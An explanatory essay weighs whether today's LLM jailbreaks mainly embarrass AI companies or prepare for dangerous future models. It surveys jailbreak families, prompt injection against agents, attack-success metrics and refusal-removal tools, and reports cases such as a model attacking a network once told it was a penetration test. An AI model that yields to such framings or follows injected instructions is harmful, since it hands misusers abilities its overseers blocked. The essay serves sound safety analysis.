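# Are today's AI jailbreaks mainly a reputational problem, or preparation for dangerous future models?

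## What a jailbreak is and what the dispute is about

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the forbidden output ranges from an offensive joke to working malware. Researchers have been finding jailbreaks since chatbots became widely used in late 2022. Each time a developer closes one loophole, another opens, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026.

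People disagree about whether jailbreaks are mainly an embarrassment to AI companies or early evidence of a weakness that will become dangerous once models can do more.

### How a model comes to refuse, and how a jailbreak gets round it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Several measures, called safeguards, can stop the request. Anthropic lists four kinds for its model Claude Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

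The first safeguard against misuse is restricting who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities quickly, and OpenAI later did the same with similar technology.

Refusal training comes next, and it teaches a model to decline harmful requests by itself. A model that has only learned the patterns in its training text will often answer any request. Developers therefore train it further on thousands of requests it should refuse, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the responses they want. The model learns from these examples to recognise other forbidden requests, though The Spokesman-Review describes the method as only partly effective.

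A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's output classifiers score an answer word fragment by word fragment as the model writes it, and can cut it off midway. Developers have to decide how cautious to make a classifier. A consultant testing a client's network with permission sends much the same requests as an attacker, and Anthropic acknowledges that the only difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. For Fable 5, the company set a wide "safety margin", which means the classifiers block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

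Monitoring happens after the event, when the developer searches its records for suspicious activity and bans accounts. This is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. However, the volume of traffic is very large, and companies are wary of banning legitimate customers.

Most jailbreaks target refusal training. Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) sorts them into a few families. Some present the request as fiction or professional work. Others hide its meaning in code words, odd spellings or another language, or start with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several exchanges. Some fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying, and some use strings of characters that interfere with what the model learned in training. Researchers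 in Italy got past the refusals of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry.

All of these work because developers train a model to follow instructions but refuse some of them, and no set of training examples covers every way of phrasing a request. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work on a second try. And a model has no good way to check a user's claim about who they are. The security firm LayerX found in April 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network if the user described the job as a penetration test, an authorised simulated attack. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it, and closing it would also have hindered professional penetration testers.

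A bypass is a successful use of a jailbreak, and bypassing one safeguard doesn't necessarily defeat the others. The classifier may catch a disguised request that the model would answer, and a user who gets past both still leaves a record that the monitoring team can find. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without the classifiers or monitoring. They can also remove the refusal training, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary. The Spokesman-Review describes a tool called Heretic that does this with very little effort.

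### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

News reports often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a different kind of attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which jailbreaking attempts to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application built on top of one. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted text to the trusted instructions that the application's developer wrote.

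In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any victims are other people, whereas in a prompt injection someone else attacks the user. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describing how attackers hide malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources to trick an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or sending messages). For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, one of the emails may contain an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger.

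People disagree about whether jailbreaking is a type of prompt injection. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, put it under "direct" prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification. The distinction matters here because the two attacks cause harm differently. A prompt injection lets the attacker use someone else's access, to an inbox or a bank account, so it can do damage even if the model has no dangerous knowledge. With a jailbreak, the attacker gains only what the model itself can do. Evidence that prompt injection already hurts people is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks.

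### Attack success rates and universal jailbreaks

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's robustness, meaning how well it holds against people trying to defeat it, by the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack gets a forbidden answer in a specified test. Kumari cites an Anthropic test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which adding the company's classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%.

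Such a number means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. Willison reports results from a paper by 14 researchers, some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Weak attacks with fixed prompts got past one defence, Circuit Breaker, 8% of the time, while an automated attacker that could revise its prompts and try again succeeded 100% of the time.

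Success rates also depend on whether they measure one attempt or several. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a person who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^100). For prompt injection, the tracker's published rates count a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks works, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports, so they are not directly comparable with the single-attempt rates.

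Real attempts are not independent draws with the same chance of success, as a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026 illustrates. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, ever succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, so if every message had carried the same 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who persisted would have succeeded. Either most participants gave up early or a minority had most of the skill, and probably both are true. The success rate per message is therefore a poor guide to how many people could jailbreak a model.

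A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. Testers define success differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents the non-profit research group's ranking of safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic set a stricter test for an earlier contest, whose results it published in 2025. A single jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, whereas FAR.AI's threshold would have required eight. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, for a prize of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a technique that answered only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

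A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm usually takes many steps. A jailbreak that gets someone an answer about only one stage of building a weapon leaves them stuck at the next, whereas a universal jailbreak is likely to work for every stage.

### The two readings

On the reputational view, today's jailbreaks mainly embarrass companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar have argued that someone who gets past the safeguards obtains little that they could not have got from a search engine, an existing criminal tool or an unprotected model.

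Those who see jailbreaks as preparation argue that misusers can do more harm as models grow more capable, and that later models will have abilities that only safeguards keep out of the wrong hands. They also argue that a developer who waits for a dangerous model before working on robustness will start too late, because robustness takes time to build. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards in its tests to more than a year of steady investment.

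A simple product shows where the two part company:

*expected harm = number of people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × loss if they succeed*

The chance here applies to a person's whole effort, not to a single message. Uplift is how much more a misuser can do with the model than with the best tools otherwise available. It can be quantified as the amount by which the model raises the probability that a misuser carries out the harm. The product is then the harm the model adds to what would have happened without it.

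On the reputational reading, uplift or loss is near zero today, so multiplying the two by the chance of a bypass gives a small result even if people often get past the safeguards. On the preparation reading, uplift and loss will both rise, and the chance of a bypass cannot be reduced quickly. The invented numbers below show what that would mean.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
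| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 50% | 50% |
| Uplift (added probability of carrying out the harm) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Loss if they succeed | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm in a year | $500,000 | $50 million |

Uplift and expected harm have both risen a hundredfold, while the attack success rate, if it tracks the chance of a bypass, has not changed. To bring expected harm back to $500,000, the developer would have to cut the chance of a bypass from 50% to 0.5%.

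The product is a simplification. Its factors can affect one another. A more capable model may attract more people who want to misuse it, and a reputation for strong safeguards may deter some of them. Multiplying averages also gives a wrong estimate if the people best at getting past safeguards are experts who gain least from the answers. A refused attacker can try another company's model, so a strong safeguard on one model may only redirect the attempt.

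Industry schemes for rating jailbreaks use similar factors. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026) lists its four components: capability gain (another name for uplift), capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores low on gain, because black-market services already sell such attacks. Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July 2026. It adds the scores on its four axes, whereas the formula above multiplies its factors. But if capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating without further scoring, just as a zero in the formula would make the product zero.

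Uplift also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So the uplift from an old ability can fall as other tools improve, even while new models bring new abilities.

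Developers already tie safeguards to what a model can do by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes them as a core component of such policies. A developer that relies on a threshold assumes it can lower the chance of a bypass by the time uplift and loss have risen. On the preparation reading, that assumption is doubtful.

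Reputational damage depends on how many bypasses the public sees, not on how much uplift they provide. A screenshot of a chatbot swearing at a customer can spread widely without helping any criminal. A bypass that greatly helps a criminal may never become public, because some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that the developer will not fix it. The damage can also go beyond bad press. Willison (2026) recorded that a US government directive prompted by a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for every customer in June 2026.

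## Why a successful jailbreak may add little harm

Willison calls the most common risk from jailbreaking the "screenshot attack". Someone tricks a model into writing something embarrassing and posts a screenshot, and the company gets bad press. The worst case he could think of was a model that helped a user commit a crime the user could not have managed alone, such as making and using napalm. He knew of no real example, and he thought motivated criminals had plenty of other sources. He wrote this in March 2024, well before Anthropic caught state-sponsored hackers using Claude, but his account still fits many jailbreaks that make the news.

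The parcel company DPD had a similar incident two months earlier. According to Fortune (2024), its chatbot could not connect Ashley Beauchamp, a musician from London, to a human, so he asked it for a joke, then a poem criticising the company, and then some swearing. The chatbot complied, calling itself "useless" and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". His post had nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear* reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

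DPD looked foolish and lost a chatbot feature for a while, but nobody else lost anything. Beauchamp could have written a rude poem himself, so the chatbot gave him no new ability. The incident barely counts as a jailbreak, because he only had to ask for the poem.

A chatbot error cost Air Canada more. Its chatbot told a customer, Moffatt, about a policy that did not exist, and the airline refused to honour the advice. Moffatt sued and won. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for what it says. A University of Sydney article (2026) attributes both incidents to companies launching chatbots without enough oversight. Of the two companies, however, only Air Canada lost in court, and its customer had asked an honest question rather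 than trying to trick the chatbot.

### Accidents, determined attackers and casual users

The influential 2023 essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, is based on that difference between accidental and deliberate harm. They use "model alignment" to mean methods that change the model itself, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This includes refusal training but not safety classifiers, which the essay leaves aside.

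Narayanan and his two co-authors claim that alignment has largely solved the problem of chatbots insulting people who did nothing to provoke it. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could already write homework essays, but a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" could draw an offensive stereotype out of it. Meta released a model called Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. The three authors credit alignment with making a chatbot for the general public possible. Users can still jailbreak one, but not by accident, and the authors think it silly to blame the developer when a chatbot insults the person who tricked it into doing so.

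They consider alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government that wants to find unknown flaws in software can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. Even a worldwide ban on new open-weight models would come too late to prevent disinformation and scams, because the models already released are good enough for both. These people will have an unprotected model whatever OpenAI or Anthropic does. So the defences should go where the attacks happen, on social networks for disinformation and in the software itself for hacking.

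That leaves casual users, such as a teenager who has a chatbot write dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people. The authors think alignment is very useful against such misuse, as one defence among several. Few teenagers will install and modify an open-weight model. They use a finished product, and its maker can withhold the settings that weaken refusals, scan for known jailbreak strings and ban accounts. These measures can be imperfect as long as together they make misuse more trouble than it is worth.

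The boundary between casual and determined misusers has moved since 2023. With tools like Heretic, a scammer no longer needs to pay a specialist to remove a model's refusals. This strengthens the argument that determined attackers have a substitute, but it weakens the argument about teenagers, because more of them can now get the same substitute.

The essay's silence on classifiers matters less than it might seem, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

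### Content moderation or software security

How alarming a jailbreak looks depends partly on what it is compared to. In software security, a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. Narayanan and colleagues accept the comparison to software security for models with access to personal data, such as Google's chatbot Bard after Google connected it to Gmail, because of prompt injection. For a plain chatbot that can only write objectionable text, they prefer to compare alignment to content moderation on social media. Moderators miss posts every day, and one missed post usually does little damage, although the misses can add up.

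Refusal training does rather well compared with moderation on social networks. Moderation tends to lag behind new kinds of abuse and takes a lot of manual work, whereas a trained model can often recognise a harmful request that its developer never thought of. If the model fails, the developer can still search the logs and block the offender, as a social network would have done anyway.

The comparison depends on developers being able to learn from failures. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and 0.1% of them get through, which makes 100 failures. If each does $50 of damage, the month's total is $5,000, and the developer can study the failures and close the loophole. But if, at the same 0.1% success rate, one of the hundred helps somebody cause a billion dollars of damage, closing the loophole afterwards doesn't undo the harm to the victims.

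The three authors wrote that alignment would become more important as AI systems gained autonomy and people used them for more consequential work, and that the content moderation analogy might then no longer be appropriate. This has started to happen. They had in mind a plain chatbot that could write a threatening letter, but the Claude that LayerX tested would attack a computer network.

However, they advise against relying on model alignment at all for catastrophic risks until someone finds a fundamentally better technique. They agree with many people on the preparation side that refusals are brittle, but disagree with them about whether to strengthen refusals or build defences elsewhere.

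### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Sometimes someone misusing a model has no reason to bypass its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, such as a request to click a link because a project has an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

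They see the same pattern in biology. Information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and a would-be bioterrorist's real difficulties are obtaining raw materials, keeping cultures alive without getting infected, and spreading the result. Most of this person's questions would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies either, because they can ask for an accurate summary of a news article and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

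If they are right, a jailbreak often contributes less than the model's total uplift, because it adds only what the forbidden answers provide beyond the permitted ones. Suppose a jailbroken model raises a fraudster's chance of success from 10% to 15%, but innocent-looking requests alone would have raised it to 14%. The jailbreak then adds one percentage point, and a perfect safeguard would prevent no more than that.

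Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences downstream of the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also want regulators and researchers to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Using this approach, they and their collaborators judged that open-weight models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from non-consensual sexual images. The restrictions on Claude Mythos suggest that the judgement about software flaws is out of date.

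A correction to the essay points to a weakness in its main argument. The essay originally listed non-consensual sexual images as content a model could identify as harmful without further context. A reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. The correction accepts this but adds that refusing all nudes is still worthwhile, because it burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. The same reasoning can justify broad refusals in virology or hacking if the potential harm is large enough. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin. Safeguards therefore burden honest users more when a model lacks context, but they may still be justified.

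The two authors still support red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before misusers do. They want red teams to find out what a model would newly allow misusers to do, such as automating a whole attack from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces, rather than whether anyone can misuse it, since someone always can. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that discovered a dangerous use it could not prevent would have to admit to releasing the model knowingly, and so would be better off not looking. This work is also a kind of preparation for dangerous models, even though it puts little weight on fixing jailbreaks.

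### How long before there is a substitute

Much of the case that a jailbreak adds little harm depends on whether a misuser blocked by one model's safeguards can find something about as good elsewhere. They can for some abilities but not others, and this changes over time.

The best closed models are generally ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a new ability tends to appear first in a model behind a company's safeguards and later in one that anyone can download. Until then, anyone who wants to misuse that ability and can't afford to train a model has to get past those safeguards or find a company with weaker ones.

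Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by nine months, a figure invented for illustration, and in January a closed model becomes the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw. Someone who jailbreaks it in March gets help that no free tool offers. By December an open-weight model can do the same work, and the same jailbreak adds almost nothing. A lag of months is enough to undermine the substitution premise for the newest abilities, though the premise still holds for old ones. Open-weight models could already write convincing scams in 2023, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A closed model's refusal to write a scam will therefore never again be much of an obstacle to a fraudster willing to use an open-weight model.

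The lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. If models barely improve in nine months, a free model that is nine months behind is a good substitute for the best one. But if the length of job a model can complete doubles every four and a half months, the free model can only complete jobs a quarter as long. An average over general tests may also mislead, because open-weight models could be much closer to the frontier in essay writing than in hacking, or the reverse.

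On this view, a safeguard on a frontier model mostly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Software companies with early access to a model that finds flaws can repair many of them before attackers have an equivalent model. A nine-month delay would help less against a threat whose countermeasures take years to build.

A jailbreak may also add little when other closed models offer the same help without one. When the US government acted against Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Willison that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. If that is true, the jailbreak gave users almost no extra capability, but Anthropic had an interest in saying so.

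### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

So far the argument has assumed that a jailbroken model answers as well as it would have answered without any safeguards. Often it doesn't.

Many researchers used to count a jailbreak as successful whenever the model failed to refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could be misleading. Another team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the opening of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and her colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the full answers, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

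The group then put together 313 forbidden requests and a scoring rule that gave credit only for useful answers:

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2*

"Refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A fluent answer with no usable content scores about as badly as a refusal. Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested on three models scored poorly. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5.

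One reason is that jailbreaks can make a model less competent. To separate willingness from ability, the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained its refusals away. Dolphin would answer anyway, so any fall in its score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower Dolphin's scores, and also GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

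An attacker can do better than an average jailbreak, however. When Souly and colleagues kept only the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score rose to 0.95 on GPT-4o and 0.99 on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These scores show that the safeguards failed badly, but they are weak evidence of uplift, because the researchers deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

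A convincing answer can also be wrong. Checking whether a bomb design would work takes an expert, and researchers outside the companies rarely have an unrestricted copy of the same model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

For some tests, the researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the model not to answer questions on a topic such as maths. This made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 99% of maths questions. In other tests, they retrained the model to refuse. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and rewrote school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions to check whether the odd wording alone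 was confusing the model. Then they ran eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy*

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak. Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, had a tax of up to 91% on that set, which would leave the model with only about 8% of its answers right (93.9% × 0.09). The highest tax in any of the experiments was 92%.

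Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. One filled the conversation with examples of an assistant complying, though on Llama 3.1 70B it worked on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions. Another retrained the model to stop refusing. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. Harder maths did not consistently increase the loss, and larger models did not reduce it, at least among the three sizes of Llama 3.1 they tried. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

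PAIR was also among the most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests. The two studies used different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that produces confident, specific mistakes would score well on StrongREJECT and badly on a test of whether the answers are correct. In one of the maths examples, a jailbroken model reasoned in detail about a drug smuggler's earnings and calculated a difference of 7 kilograms, when the right answer was 20.

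The people who stand to gain most from a model's help are often those who couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they would probably not notice its mistakes. Those mistakes accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces the success rate per step by 26%, to about 70%, the chance of getting all ten right falls to about 3%.

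This protection is probably weakest in hacking. An attacker can run code, see that it fails and ask again, whereas a mistake in a laboratory protocol may not show up for weeks. An attacker can also choose a jailbreak that lowers the quality of the model's answers less. Nikolić and her co-authors mention an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, in which jailbroken models carried out multi-step tasks with little loss of quality, although its designers tested only one jailbreak that way. All of these results come from models now well behind the frontier.

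### Harms that need no uplift

Some outputs are harmful even if they don't make anyone more capable, and sexual imagery of children is the clearest example. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an exception to their own thesis because the material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they say it is important to train models to refuse such requests. A developer whose model produces it can hardly argue that the user could have got the same thing from an open-weight model.

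The formula for expected harm works badly in such cases. If an unprotected image generator exists, the uplift is close to zero, and so is the estimated harm. The formula may be a reasonable way to estimate how much harm one more safeguard would prevent worldwide, but it is a poor way to decide what a company may let its product make. The same is true, on a much smaller scale, of the other exception, memorised copyrighted text, because the output is itself the problem even if a pirated copy is easy to find online.

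For harassment, the best tools otherwise available may be the wrong baseline for measuring uplift, because the harasser may not go looking for them. The teenager with dozens of fake messages could have written them all himself or found an unprotected model to do it, but he might have given up after three. For him, a convenient chatbot may add a good deal, and a refusal could be enough to stop him even if a professional criminal would get around it in minutes.

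Self-harm advice differs most from the usual picture of misuse, because the person who gets past the safeguard is also the one in danger. They may use the same methods as other jailbreakers, such as telling a fictional story or claiming to be doing research. But a person in a crisis will not necessarily look for the information elsewhere, even though it may well be available. A refusal that deters them for one evening, or directs them to someone who can help, may therefore matter a great deal, even if a patient attacker would get past it.

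## The argument for working on robustness before models are dangerous

People who want to fix jailbreaks early often agree that today's jailbreaks add little harm. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it did not think the best models of the time posed "truly catastrophic risks", but thought future models might, and wanted to work on jailbreaks before they did.

The researcher Aidan O'Gara had made the same argument at greater length in an online post in December 2023. With the assumptions he added as caveats, it runs roughly like this:

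1. Later models will give misusers substantial uplift.
2. Developers will offer those models to the public.
3. Safeguards will then be what stands between misusers and that uplift.
4. Making safeguards robust takes years.
5. So the work has to start before the dangerous models arrive.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that work on today's models will still be useful on later ones.

### Whether later models will help, and who can use them

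O'Gara worried most about biological weapons. He cited a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates used a jailbreak to question chatbots about pandemics. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and given advice on how to obtain them. O'Gara admitted that the models still lacked key information, and he wasn't sure they were more useful than a textbook or a search engine. For his view of future models, he relied on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told Congress that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them.

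Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less convinced. He replied that laboratory work would still require physical trial and error, and that few competent people want to kill on a huge scale. The disagreement continued a month later in the comments on Greenblatt and Shlegeris (2024), *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. Someone who tests models for biological risk reported retraining an open-weight Llama model to design bioweapons, and found its answers much scarier than a Google search. Greenblatt doubted that such models made a bioweapon more than four times easier to build. The tester guessed that the true factor was closer to 4 than to 1.25.

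Neither had a measurement. Greenblatt suggested an experiment to get one. Biology undergraduates would work on a research project for at least a week, and ideally more than four, with a random half allowed to use a language model, and experts would grade the results. Until someone runs experiments like that on a given model, the first premise is a forecast about that model.

The second premise fails if a developer keeps a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos. It also fails if an open-weight model is just as dangerous, because safeguards on closed models then protect very little. O'Gara acknowledged both possibilities but expected closed models to stay ahead and misusers to have access to them for the next few years.

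The third premise is too strong. O'Gara himself saw robustness as one layer of defence, alongside removing hazardous material from training data, making companies legally liable and improving biosecurity. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, favours measures that limit or respond to harm where they are good enough, because restricting what a model can do also hurts legitimate users. For example, a model that refuses to produce anything violent can't help analyse a violent novel. But GovAI accepts even fairly blunt restrictions if the potential harm is severe. The premise is therefore most convincing for irreversible harms against which other defences are weak, a description that fits a pandemic much better than a phishing campaign.

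### Ten years of defences that failed

The claim that robustness takes years comes mostly from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In 2013 researchers found that they could make tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, and cause a classifier to mislabel it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. If *x* is the original picture and *f* is the classifier, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

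*f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*, with no pixel changed by more than a small amount *ε*.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate how much a change to each pixel would affect the output. The attacker can use this quantity, called the gradient, to choose which pixels to change and in which direction.

Researchers have since written thousands of papers on the problem. Nicholas Carlini, a leading specialist in breaking defences, estimated that 90% of the published ones were roughly useless. Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined nine defences that a major conference had just accepted and found that seven worked by making it hard to calculate the gradient, which attacks usually use to find a classifier's mistakes. The classifier still made the same mistakes, and new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got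 past thirteen more, whose designers had tried to test them against attackers who adapt.

One method that did help is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging change allowed and trains the classifier to label the altered picture correctly:

*choose the model that minimises the average, over all pictures, of the largest error any allowed δ can cause.*

Even so, when O'Gara wrote, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10, a simple image test with ten categories, misclassified about three in ten images under a limited attack. Someone writing a jailbreak, by contrast, can type anything.

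Redwood Research had a similar experience with text. It tried to build a system that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt, using a classifier to screen the continuations. Even after the project's adversarial training, one of the researchers found a failure in about 40 minutes. In the passage, a character's eyes exploded and he died, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

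However, a chatbot's developer has advantages that the designer of an image classifier usually lacks. Attackers don't normally have a copy of the model, and the developer can watch them, ban them and close loopholes as they appear. O'Gara also thought text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. And the developer only needs safeguards that rarely let through help with a few dangerous subjects, not a model that is right about every input. The strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests took a year or more of work, which is a long time for an AI company but much less than a decade.

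Some of the improvement in robustness may also come without deliberate work. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that the first dangerous models would be considerably more robust just because they were larger or built differently. Gleave (2024) discusses this question in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*.

### How much an early start gains

The time during which a dangerous model would lack robust safeguards is

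*unprotected time = date work starts + time the work takes − date the capability arrives,*

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that a public model first becomes able to give serious help with some catastrophic harm in January 2030. All the dates and durations here are invented.

| Work starts | If robustness takes one year | If robustness takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | No unprotected time | No unprotected time |
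| January 2029 | No unprotected time | 3 years |
| January 2030 | 1 year | 4 years |

A developer can safely wait until 2029 if robustness takes one year to achieve, but waiting that long is a serious mistake if it takes four. So people who agree about when dangerous models will arrive can still disagree about whether to start now.

Nobody knows in advance when the dangerous capability will arrive, which favours starting earlier. Suppose robustness takes four years to achieve and the capability is equally likely to arrive in January of 2028, 2030 or 2032. If work starts in January 2026, the period without protection is two years for the first date and zero for the other two, an average of eight months. If work starts two years later, the periods are four years, two years and zero, an average of two years.

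The table overstates the benefit if open-weight models catch up quickly. With the hypothetical nine-month lag from the previous section, anyone could download a model with the 2030 capability by October of that year. A developer who started too late would leave its model unprotected for three years, but robust safeguards would have kept the capability from determined misusers for only the first nine months. But safeguards that work for one capability may also work for the next, which open-weight models would take another nine months to match.

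A period without safeguards need not be dangerous, because a developer can keep the model private until they are ready. Starting work on safeguards late then means lost revenue and lost benefits to users. Holding the model back takes more restraint the longer the delay, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar. *Catastrophic risks from unsafe AI*, a presentation on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reducing this lag as a way to "compress the curve" of risk, and adds that safeguards tested early can improve before anyone depends on them.

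### Jailbreaks as evidence that developers lack control

Some people think jailbreaks are worrying even when the answers are harmless. Scott Alexander argued this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. Users had found that ChatGPT would answer forbidden questions if they wrote in a cutesy internet dialect or in base 64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. Alexander was concerned that OpenAI had put great effort into preventing these answers and failed, whether or not readers cared about hotwired cars or racist chatbots. The people he had spoken to admitted that they had no better method for much smarter models that might one day control vital infrastructure.

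If he is right, a jailbreak is bad news whenever the developer had really tried to prevent the output, regardless of the uplift in the formula for expected harm.

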